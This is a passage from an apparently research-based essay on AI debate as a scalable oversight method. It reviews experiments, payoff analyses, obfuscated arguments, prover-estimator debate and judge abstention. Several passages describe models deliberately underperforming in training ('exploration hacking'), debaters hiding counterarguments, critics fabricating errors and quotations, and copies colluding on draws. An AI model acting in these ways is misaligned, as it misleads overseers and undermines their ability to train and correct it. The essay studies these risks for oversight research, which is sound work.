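Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. They could measure persuasiveness without knowing the right answers, by counting how often a debater won, but they needed those answers to set up the debates. If they had picked two of the four options at random, only half the debates would have included the correct one, and even a perfect judge could not have scored above 50%.

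### Letting one debater choose

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and reduced each question to the correct answer and one incorrect answer. When sides were assigned, debate gave better results than consultancy on all the tasks. Debate also gave better results than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but results were mixed otherwise.

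They also introduced "open debate", in which one debater, the protagonist, defends whichever answer it prefers. The protagonist chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with images. When it chose wrongly, judges noticed far more often than when a lone consultant chose wrongly.

This is encouraging, but it depends on the opponent always being assigned the remaining answer. There were only two answers, so when the protagonist chose the wrong one, the opponent got the correct one. If the opponent had also chosen freely and made the same choices, both would have defended the wrong answer on 12%, 16% and 29% of the questions respectively. Kenton and colleagues left for future work a game in which both debaters choose freely.

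Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI model says. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the judge will be right 90% of the time too, although nobody is overseeing the model at all. They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. Their agent score difference is

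log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer when the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the incorrect answer when the model argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the difference is zero, as it should be. In a small test with 100 questions, debate came out ahead of every other method they tried.

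The agent score difference is a better guide to what training would reward, but it still depends on a correct opponent. Each question has two answers, so the score difference measures how well a debater does when arguing for the false answer against an opponent arguing for the true one. In open-ended debates, both debaters may often be arguing for false answers, and a false answer could do much better there. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also caution that their debaters were instructed to be honest or dishonest, and that a model following such instructions may not argue like one that learned dishonesty on its own.

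### What the accuracy figures are conditional on

An accuracy of 84% or 88% estimates how often a judge picks the correct answer when the question has one clear answer, one debater defends it, and the other defends a particular wrong answer. The debaters and judges in the older experiments were people or models that are now several generations old, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest. The design is still in use. Carro and colleagues used much stronger models in 2026 and still made sure that one of the two statements was correct.

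The closest thing to an exception is the mathematics training that Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026. The model wrote its own solution, and nothing ensured that it was right. The judge ruled on that solution alone, and a critic always argued against it. Whenever the solution was wrong, the critic was on the right side, even if it criticised the wrong line. The training therefore removed the guarantee that a correct solution was on offer, but one side of the argument was still always correct.

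None of these experiments gave a judge two competing answers that were both false, so they do not measure how confident judges would be in the winner of such a debate or how often judges would notice a problem with both answers.

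## Why training is supposed to prevent two wrong debaters

Supporters of debate can reply that two wrong debaters won't stay wrong, because either could win by switching to the truth. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100 and Bob says 27. Either would do better to give the correct count, 25, and expose the other's error. Two wrong debaters are therefore not in equilibrium, so training that rewards winning should move at least one of them to the correct answer.

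### The argument from switching

We can make this argument exact by separating the choice of answers from the arguing that follows, as Kovařík and Carey (2019) do in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. Once both debaters have answered, optimal arguing gives each a definite expected payoff. Let v(a, b) be the expected payoff to a debater who answers a against an opponent who answers b. The rules treat the debaters alike, so v(b, a) = −v(a, b), and two identical answers give both debaters an expected payoff of zero.

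Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the correct answer beats any false one 80% of the time, and two false answers are evenly matched. Then v(25, 26) is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Alice's payoffs are:

| | Bob says 25 | Bob says 26 | Bob says 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice says 25 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Alice says 26 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice says 27 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

If Alice says 26 and Bob says 27, both expect a payoff of 0. Alice can raise hers to 0.6 by saying 25 instead. That lowers Bob's to −0.6, and he can get back to 0 by saying 25 too. Only when both say 25 does neither gain by changing answers.

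The reasoning doesn't depend on the 80% figure. If a question has one correct answer t, and v(t, f) is above zero for every false answer f, then no equilibrium includes a false answer. In a game with symmetrical payoffs like these, both debaters expect a payoff of 0 in equilibrium. If Bob ever gave a false answer, Alice could expect more than 0 by always answering t.

A developer can't tell from the scores whether the switch has happened, because each debater wins half the time whether they are equally wrong or equally right. To see whether their debaters were still learning, Kenton and colleagues set each one against opponents from slightly earlier and later stages of training. Neither seemed to improve much after about 40% of the training. This kind of test shows when debaters have stopped learning, but not whether their answers are correct by then.

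The argument assumes that a debater knows the correct answer and can state it, that this answer beats false ones before this particular judge, that training finds the switch to that answer, and that the two debaters actually oppose each other.

### Knowing the answer

A debater who believes that 51 is prime can't switch its answer to 25, whatever the reward. The argument shows at most that debaters will give the best answer they know. Barnes and Christiano accept this limit in *Debate update*. They want a model to tell its supervisors everything it knows, and they are concerned with models that know a plan will do harm, not with models that are mistaken.

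The rules can also exclude the correct answer. If debaters may answer only yes or no, neither can switch to "it depends". The AI safety researcher Abram Demski relayed this objection from Misha Yagudin in a 2020 online discussion about how people should judge debates.

Even a debater who knows the answer may be unable to argue for it. Barnes and Christiano distinguish what a model works out step by step from what it learns from many examples. An experienced physicist may look at a problem and be justifiably 90% sure of the answer, yet have no argument that a layperson could check. AI models learn a great deal from examples, and UK AISI warns that this knowledge may be hard to turn into deductive arguments.

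### Flaws that nobody can find

The correct answer also has to win the debate, but in their physics debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably knowing which one to attack would amount to finding the factors, which is far harder. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the judge could see that one side's argument is much easier to check than the other's.

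They also give a general method. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, because in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false. She then splits each statement in the same way, using a new 50% claim each time. That gives four statements, one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 statements, only one of which is false.

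Bob knows that F is false, so he knows Alice's argument has a flaw somewhere. If he challenges a statement at random, he has about a 0.1% chance of picking the flawed one. Otherwise the judge checks the statement and finds that it is correct. Bob can insist that the mistake must be in another statement, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano could build arguments of this sort for all the physics questions they studied, and the honest arguments were not much easier to judge. They wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 steps. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

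An obfuscated argument can undermine the argument from switching just by drawing with the true answer. If v(25, 26) is 0, a debater gains nothing by moving from 26 to 25, and two wrong debaters can be in equilibrium. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. Prover-estimator debate, a later format, aims to keep debaters from benefiting from obfuscated arguments, but it works only for questions where small errors in the inputs don't change the answer.

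### Too little time for the truth

The truth can lose even when nobody is able to lie. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the world is a list of facts, each debater may reveal N of them, and the judge updates correctly on each one. Every answer is a number between 0 and 1. Alice's payoff is

|judge's final estimate − Bob's answer| − |judge's final estimate − Alice's answer|,

so she does well by being closer than Bob to what the judge ends up believing. If the correct answer depends on N facts or fewer, optimal debaters always give it, because either of them could reveal everything relevant. If it depends on even one more fact, their answers can be badly wrong.

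Suppose a plan is safe only if ten conditions all hold, and the judge gives each a probability of 1/2. All ten do hold, so the correct answer is 1. Each debater can reveal five facts. A debater arguing that the plan is safe reveals that five of the conditions hold, while the opponent reveals irrelevant facts. The judge is still unsure about the other five conditions, so puts the probability that the plan is safe at (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. Debaters who foresee this will both answer 0.03. If one of them answered 1 instead, that debater's payoff would fall from 0 to about −0.97. In the only equilibrium, both debaters are wrong.

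In another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the question is whether the number of true facts on a list is odd or even. If neither debater has time to reveal the whole list, the judge stays at 50% until the end. The only optimal answer is then 0.5, although the correct answer is always 0 or 1.

A debater can also use up the opponent's time. Alice's objection about the passport took one statement to raise and one to answer, but Kovařík and Carey describe objections that take several statements to answer. A judge with limited patience may stop while a baseless objection still looks sound.

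They suggest that a debate probably isn't tracking the truth if its result depends heavily on who speaks last. This test would miss the problem with the ten conditions, where the judge ends up at 0.03 whoever speaks last.

### What the judge is inclined to believe

A debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer may argue for it just as well as its opponent argues for the right one. Most experimenters, however, treat a debater as dishonest if it defends the answer marked wrong. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what debaters believed. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 out of 300 on which each model's view stayed consistent.

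The researchers then described a judge who leaned against each model's view and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often chose the judge's side over their own, which they rarely did when they knew nothing about the judge. In the debates that followed, the actual judge had no assigned opinions, and the models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. This somewhat supports the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth. However, when a different model compared individual arguments, it rated arguments against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

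The judge, a weaker model, chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time in repeated debates, even with different debaters. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge strongly favoured the second speaker in almost every pairing, which is the warning sign that Kovařík and Carey describe. These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether debate favours true answers. But it suggests that debaters who are free to choose an answer will pick one they expect the judge to accept. If the judge leans towards a false answer, both debaters may choose it.

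A judge can also misuse good criticism. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of models on code and logic problems and found that debate improved on consultancy in three of them. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two pairings, judges checked far less once a critic had spoken. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, a risk that a varied jury may reduce.

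### Whether training finds the switch

An equilibrium depends on all the strategies a debater could use, but training rewards only those the debater tries. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a hard question once in 10,000 attempts, and training includes 800 attempts at that question. The correct answer has about an 8% chance of appearing at all. If it does appear, the debater still has to defend it and may lose for lack of practice, in which case training would discourage the correct answer. UK AISI warns that training can settle at a point where small changes don't help although a large one would, and says it has no good evidence against this possibility.

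Demski worried that an honest judge would give debaters poor guidance. Early in training, both debaters are bad, so when one catches the other in a lie, the judge learns little about which answer is right and has little reason to reward the debater who caught it. Late in training, the judge may assume that whoever answered first took the best answer, and ignore the second debater's criticisms.

In Demski's example, two debaters add up a long list for a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. One says 92 and refuses to explain. The other says 91 and splits it into 50 for the first half and 41 for the second. Explaining is riskier because it gives the opponent two more numbers to attack.

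Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, replied that the judge should assume that each debater could have defended any unchallenged statement in the time remaining. A debater who breaks the sum into parts would then beat one who won't. Christiano accepted that this assumption is false at the beginning of training. Even at the end, it means only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. For Christiano, the open research question was what a judge can infer when two rival answers both seem defensible.

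Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, prove that debaters can stay wrong indefinitely even though a winning strategy exists. In one of their examples, a proposer repeatedly answers the same yes-or-no question, each time using one of two arguments. With the strong argument, the judge rules correctly whatever the responder says. With the weak one, the judge rules whichever way the responder suggests. The proposer doesn't know which argument is which. It starts with a random answer and argument, keeps them as long as it wins, and tries another combination when it loses. One time in four, it starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the responder agrees, the proposer wins, so it never switches and is wrong in every round.

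A responder that wants to win should never agree. But Lechner and colleagues show that if it cares only about its worst case, all its replies are equally good, because in that case it loses every round. If it instead tries to avoid losing rounds it could have won, it always disputes, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded early in training but rarely later, which suggests that ordinary rewards may be enough to prevent this failure.

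Two of their other results are harder to dismiss. In one constructed problem, opposed debaters can be wrong half the time even when they pursue the better goal, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. For some problems, the number of wrong answers also grows in proportion to the judge's errors times the number of mistakes the debaters would have made with a perfect judge. These are worst cases, and real training may go better.

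A model might also avoid the switch on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies models that strategically change what they try during training to influence the result. Some common training methods compare several attempts at a task and reinforce the better ones. If a model never attempts the correct answer, these methods can't reinforce it.

Jang and colleagues built models that deliberately did badly at biosecurity or AI research tasks. These models kept doing badly through further training that rewarded success, while performing normally on related tasks. Monitoring could detect them, and training on examples of good work quickly restored the missing skills. The team also found that leading models, when they had enough information about their training, sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back, but were less inclined to do it. Brown, Kirch and colleagues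 have tried to build debate models that similarly persist in underperforming on some topics but not others.

In a debate, a model could hold back a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. UK AISI considers this a major gap in the case for debate and doesn't yet know how to rule it out. One idea is to stop training one debater and keep training the other against it. If the first debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't manipulating the training.

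### Opponents who share the same mistakes

Opposite rewards don't give debaters different knowledge. If each debater is wrong on 20% of questions, both are wrong on 4% when their errors are independent, but on 20% when they are copies of one model and miss the same questions. Christiano's rule for judges doesn't help with these shared mistakes. Neither debater will challenge them, and the judge will wrongly assume that either could have defended them.

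Copies also tend to give the same answer, which leaves them nothing to argue about and training nothing to reward. Rules that make them disagree can cause a different problem. Demski pointed out that if the rules push both debaters away from the same answer, and that answer was the best one, both are probably wrong.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested discarding rounds in which the answers match and sampling again. Shah argued that if the answers almost always match, training is probably finished. Demski replied that two copies may agree long before they have found a good answer, and that most random changes to an answer make it much worse. Shah also proposed an entropy bonus, which rewards varied answers and shrinks as training goes on, and a statistical method for producing different answers more efficiently. Demski agreed that some version of this would probably work.

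Variety makes a rare correct answer more likely to turn up. But it can't supply an answer that the model never produces, and it doesn't help a debater notice a false step that both sides believe.

### Debaters told to be wrong

The most direct evidence that training can produce the switch comes from an experiment by Kenton and colleagues. They told a model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems but still rewarded it for convincing the judge. At first the model obeyed, though it sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, and its peak accuracy was about the same as that of a model never given the instruction.

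The model learned to ignore its instruction to be wrong even without a critic. The critic helped afterwards by making it harder for the model to learn to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model that is following an instruction to be wrong may be easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

The critic did not become honest in the same way. With a weaker judge and instructions to mislead, it invented arithmetic errors, and training never stopped this. Even without those instructions, critics facing the weaker judge fabricated quotations. In another test, a model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict.

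For trained systems, the premise that most clearly fails is that the truth reliably wins before the judge. Kenton and colleagues, who set word limits for their debaters, think debaters will learn to fool the judge by default unless developers restrict them. The premise that training finds the switch has held up in mathematics, where the model could already solve many of the problems. It is largely untested on open-ended questions where the correct answer is rare, and nobody knows whether ordinary models would deliberately avoid the switch.

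These experiments also leave open how often two copies make the same mistake. They could not show whether two debaters who start with different false answers, and are free to change them, would switch to the true one. The critic in the mathematics training never had to propose a rival answer, and the debaters in the earlier self-play experiment by Arnesen and colleagues couldn't choose their sides.

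## Declining to pick a winner

The 2018 rules require the judge to name a winner. But a judge who suspects that both debaters are wrong could instead abstain, accepting neither answer. This can happen in several ways. A debater can argue that nobody can settle the question. The judge can give each answer a probability and let users decide whether it is high enough to act on. Or the judge can refuse any answer that its debater hasn't positively proved.

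Some decisions leave no room for abstention. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) describe a politician who hears two economists argue about raising the minimum wage. Each economist presents four historical examples, and the politician commits in advance to a rule for choosing a winner. The rule may involve chance, but the economists' probabilities of winning must add up to one. This makes sense because the politician must either raise the wage or not, whereas the traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali can also stay at home.

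### Arguing that nobody can know

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. On the vacation question, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that she can't offset with one of Alaska's.

Their more exact example is a board game in which the debaters may play only 100 moves. Alice claims that 100 moves are too few to settle who wins from a given position. They test this by playing, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within the limit, he has shown that the position can be settled; otherwise, Alice has shown that the result depends on longer lines of play. Alice has to force a long game on an opponent who is trying to end it, not just point out that long games exist. In Go, for example, professional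 games rarely last more than 400 moves, although people have constructed games of more than 10^47.

The game stays zero-sum because "nobody can know" wins or loses like any other answer. The difficulty is deciding how easily it should win. If it always wins, debaters will never give any other answer and debate will be useless, which developers would notice. But Irving and colleagues warn that developers might not notice when a debater should admit ignorance and doesn't, if the opponent can't win by pointing this out.

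Pleading ignorance is also the wrong response when both answers are false. If Alice says there are 26 primes below 100 and Bob says 27, the true number, 25, is easy to find. A debater who noticed that both were wrong would have to argue for "none of these", and the rules would have to allow that answer.

### How sure the judge has to be

Suppose that accepting a correct answer gains 1, accepting a wrong one loses L, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer is correct with probability p, accepting it is worth

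p − (1 − p)L

on average. This is above zero only when

p > L / (1 + L).

If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a success, L is 1 and the judge should accept any answer that is more likely than not to be correct. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the threshold for that probability rises to 0.9, and at 99 times it rises to 0.99.

The rule works only if p is the probability that the answer is correct, not the probability that it is correct assuming one of the two answers is. In the earlier example where A beat B decisively, A's probability was 0.41, but a judge who ignored the possibility that both were wrong put it at 0.91. With L = 9, that judge would accept A and expect to gain about 0.09. The true expectation is 0.41 − 0.59 × 9, a loss of about 4.9.

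If the probability that both answers are wrong is n, the probability that A is right is at most 1 − n. So the judge should abstain whenever n is above 1 / (1 + L), however badly B lost the debate. With L = 9, the judge should abstain if there is more than a 10% chance that both answers are wrong.

Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability p scored log₂ p, minus 0.05 for each time the judge continued the debate. Staying at 50-50 scored −1, putting 90% on the correct answer scored −0.15, and putting 90% on the wrong one scored −3.32. Under this kind of score, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. But the two probabilities had to add up to 100%, so a judge who thought both answers were wrong could only have answered 50-50, which would have looked the same as being unable to choose. The same formula works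 with a third option for "neither".

### Accepting only what someone has proved

Michael and colleagues suggest that, as a fallback for confusing debates, judges could decide only when one side has given positive proof. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the same research programme, Bowman (2023) described a debate in which one debater was clearer and answered every objection, but the judge stayed at 50-50 because that debater never made a fully satisfactory case. Bowman was content for many debates to end without an answer as long as the answers judges accepted were right.

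This standard of proof makes the verdict absolute, so two false answers can both fail, which is impossible when they are only compared with each other.

The drawback is that judges can no longer count an opponent's failure to refute a claim as support for it. A judge who insisted on a complete proof would have to abstain even on a correct count of the primes below 2^100. Bowman accepted that the approach fails when the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge. Michael and colleagues hope that judges can rely more on the absence of a refutation as debaters improve and judges learn how skilled the debaters are.

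Debate still needs an opponent under a proof standard. Bowman was reluctant to rely on judges on their own to check arguments, because their reasoning would then have to be nearly infallible.

Kenton and colleagues used a rule of this kind in mathematics. Their instructions for judging a solution without a critic let the solution cite facts from a typical undergraduate degree. The judge had to mark it incorrect if it relied on a more advanced result without proving it, partly because the model might invent theorems. A wrong answer and a right answer with a gap in its proof therefore get the same verdict, so the rule isn't quite abstention. That may be fine in training, where the aim is to teach the model to fill the gap, but someone who needs the answer would want to know which of the two it was. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) separates these cases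 by letting its AI adjudicator find that a criticism is valid, that the reply to it is valid, or that the exchange is unresolved.

### What a draw pays the debaters

Abstention also changes debaters' incentives. The simplest scoring rule gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 to both sides if the judge abstains. This is still zero-sum, but it increases the reward for confusing the judge.

Suppose Bob is defending a false answer, and the judge is 95% confident in Alice's true one. If the judge has to choose a winner, Bob must bring that confidence below 50% to avoid losing. If the judge abstains when less than 90% confident, Bob only has to bring it below 90%. He no longer needs a plausible case of his own. Dodging questions and raising a few irrelevant doubts may be enough to turn his loss into a draw.

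Rewards that vary with the judge's probability avoid this sudden jump. In Bowman's version, a judge who is 75% confident in one answer gives its debater a small reward and the other debater a small penalty. If each debater's score were twice the judge's probability for their answer, minus one, then lowering the judge's confidence in the other answer from 95% to 85% would reduce Bob's loss from 0.9 to 0.7. He would still gain by making the debate less clear, but much less.

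Penalising both debaters for a draw would discourage draws, but the game would no longer be zero-sum. If each debater loses 0.5 when the judge abstains, two debaters with weak cases have a common interest in getting the judge to accept one of their answers. They could take turns holding back criticism and letting the other win. Each would then average 0 instead of −0.5, and the judge would accept false answers in debates where it should have abstained.

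Rewarding both debaters for a draw gives them a reason to leave the judge confused. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a draw gives each side 0.5. Two evenly matched debaters would both prefer a draw, because a decisive debate would give them an average of 0. Even a debater who has the true answer and would win 70% of the time can expect only 0.4 from a decisive debate. Copies of one model might find it easy to cooperate on a draw, since each can predict what the other will do.

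The scoring rule Michael and colleagues used has a mild version of this problem. Each debater scored log₂ of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. At 50-50 both scored −1. At 90-10 one scored −0.15 and the other −3.32, an average of about −1.7. Two equally good debaters would therefore score higher on average with a stalemate than with a decisive result that could go either way. This probably mattered little when the debaters were students competing for places on a leaderboard, but a model trained on the same score might learn to aim for stalemates.

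### Prover-estimator debate

Another solution is to let one side win when nobody can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) does this in a format with two unequal roles, designed to deal with obfuscated arguments.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, says how probable a "yes" is.
2. Alice breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
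3. Bob estimates how probable the subclaims are.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and they repeat the process.
5. In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates conflict with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

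Alice also gets a small payment at the start that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's estimate. Bob loses whatever she gains, so the game is zero-sum throughout.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw himself. Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9. Alice picks one and says that his estimate is too low. If we ignore how the rewards grow from round to round, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. The subclaim is true nine times in ten, so on average she gains nothing, and she would do no better by saying "too high".

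Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove soundness in an average sense. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can keep her from gaining much from false answers. The proof's procedure for constructing this Bob needs the correct answers, so training would have to find him some other way. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round can have only a few. As Irving explained in an online discussion, the two debaters also have to be similar models, because a stronger Alice could hide things from Bob.

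Completeness also requires that Alice know the correct answer to every subclaim and that her argument be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a certain drug, when two thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of error, the chance of overturning the conclusion is at most 4%. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must be right, has a ρ of 100. If each step has a 1% chance of error, there could always be a wrong step somewhere, which would make the conclusion wrong every time.

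If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true answer, she loses, because the format provides no way to distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. Like the proof standard, it rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones. But unlike in an ordinary debate between equals, developers can detect this, because Alice's average payoff falls below a known level when training has failed.

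Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, discussed the format in comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She had always regarded obfuscation as a threat to completeness. A judge can keep soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is difficult to do this without also ignoring honest arguments that are long and delicate. Barnes thought the stability condition was strong, because it excludes arguments in which errors build up, such as proofs that need every step to be right.

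That comment concerned the 2025 version, whose main theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the error in July 2026. In their summary, Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Nobody knows how often there is enough such evidence, or whether human judges can tell that it is independent.

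### Do judges know when to abstain?

The threshold rule depends on how well calibrated the judge is. If a judge is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers the judge is 70% sure of are correct, for example. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points after debates between people and 17 after consultancies. Judges of these debates tended to be underconfident when they were less than 90% sure, but they were overconfident above 90%, where a strict threshold would apply.

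When judges were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. With L = 9, accepting those answers would lose an average of about 0.2 per answer, even though the judges' stated confidence was above the threshold. Bowman reported that judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, even after months of practice. Some judges were much better than others. The two best made no mistakes in 36 debates between them, though some of that may have been luck.

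Carro and colleagues tested whether confidence could be used to filter people's verdicts. Their 507 participants read debates on topics in which they were not experts. After each debate, they chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Overall, 61.3% of the choices were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and kept only 27.6% of the choices.

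Judges' confidence is therefore informative, but judges who reported a confidence of 85 or more were right about three times in four. A developer would have to set the confidence threshold using judges' measured accuracy, not the accuracy their stated confidence implies. Accuracy measured in this experiment would still be too optimistic for debates where both debaters can be wrong, because one statement was always true here. If neither answer were correct in a fifth of debates and judges were just as confident in those, accuracy at that confidence level would fall from 75% to 60%.

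AI judges had a different weakness. Carro and colleagues gave some of them a false general belief about the topic before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the correct statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. With a true belief, it went from 91% to 93%. Debate seems to have moved this judge further towards whatever it already believed. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved after starting with a false belief, but only from 4% to 20%.

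Disagreement among judges could be another reason to abstain, as long as the judges don't just persuade each other to agree. When Carro and colleagues made panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven copies that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so a varied panel was more likely to correct its mistakes. Among human judges, weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3% accuracy, the highest of any method.

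### When "tie" is on the list

A judge may pick a winner even when it is allowed to decline. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions that people disagree about or that nobody can answer, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether parallel universes exist. They gave the questions to five language models, which could call a matter debatable when answering directly and declare a tie when judging two written answers or a debate.

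The models were generally much more likely to take sides when judging than when answering directly. Debate also made them less neutral on most kinds of question, although two of the Llama models became more neutral on a few. The proportion of ties depended mainly on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models were debating. In a separate test, GPT-4o became extremely neutral when judging one-word answers, since it had little to assess. The arguments themselves may therefore draw a judge towards one side.

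Whether a model declines to pick a side also depends on the options it is given. When Radharapu and colleagues asked GPT-4o open-ended questions without listing a neutral answer, it often picked one of the two positions anyway. They cite two 2024 studies with similar results, in which models stuck to the listed options but handled ambiguity better when the prompt warned them about it. This suggests that a judge offered only A and B will rarely answer that both are wrong.

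The result from Radharapu and colleagues isn't direct evidence about cases where both debaters are wrong, because their questions had two defensible answers rather than none. A "tie" verdict also differs from the verdict such a case needs, which is that neither answer is established. The closest test would give models factual questions on which every listed option is false, with and without "none of the above", and then add debaters arguing for two of the false options. The models in the study are also about two years old, and newer ones may behave differently.

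### Debaters who both expect to win

Admitting ignorance requires debaters to notice when their case is weak. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models debate six policy questions over three rounds. After each speech, each model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3% by the end, although the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or higher.

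Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told that their opponent was equally capable, their estimate of their chance of winning still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that this chance was exactly 50%, their estimates started at 50.0% on average but ended at 57.1%. People also overrate their chances. College debaters in an earlier study put theirs at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more from one debate to another than the models' did.

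A debater's confidence that it will win isn't the same as its confidence that it is right. Nobody had trained these models to debate, and training that rewards winning might teach them to predict results more accurately. Without such training, a losing debater may still expect to win, and so may not resign or argue that the question is unanswerable. A judge also can't infer from two confident debaters that at least one of them has a good case.

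### The price of caution

A judge who always abstains never accepts a false answer, but is useless. How much abstention is worthwhile depends on L. To illustrate this, the table applies the same scoring as before to the results from Carro and colleagues. It shows the average score per question if a user accepts every verdict, only those with a confidence of at least 85, or none.

| Cost of accepting a wrong answer (L) | Accept every verdict | Accept only confident verdicts | Accept none |
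|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.16 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 9 | −2.87 | −0.41 | 0 |

When wrong answers do little harm, the filter throws away too many correct answers. When a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the filter is the best of the three policies. When the harm is nine times the benefit, even the confident verdicts aren't reliable enough, and the user does best to ignore the debates. Fixing this takes a judge or debaters who are better at separating true answers from false ones, rather than a more cautious judge.

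Too much abstention also harms training. If draws earn no reward, debaters learn little from them about which answers are right. And if judges accept only complete proofs, a model will learn to give answers that are easy to prove, even when it could give a better one that is hard to defend.

The scoring also assumes that abstaining costs nothing. If failing to decide costs c, the judge should accept an answer when

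p > (L − c) / (1 + L).

With L = 9 and c = 2, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The traveller loses little by staying at home for a month, but a doctor whose patient is getting worse may have to act on an answer that is only 70% likely to be right.

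## Debates with more than two answers

A judge who abstains avoids accepting a false answer but still doesn't have a true one. Adding answers to the debate makes it more likely that a debater is defending a correct one, but also makes the judge's choice harder.

### What extra answers buy

Suppose each answer is correct with probability s, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n answers is correct, which researchers call coverage, is

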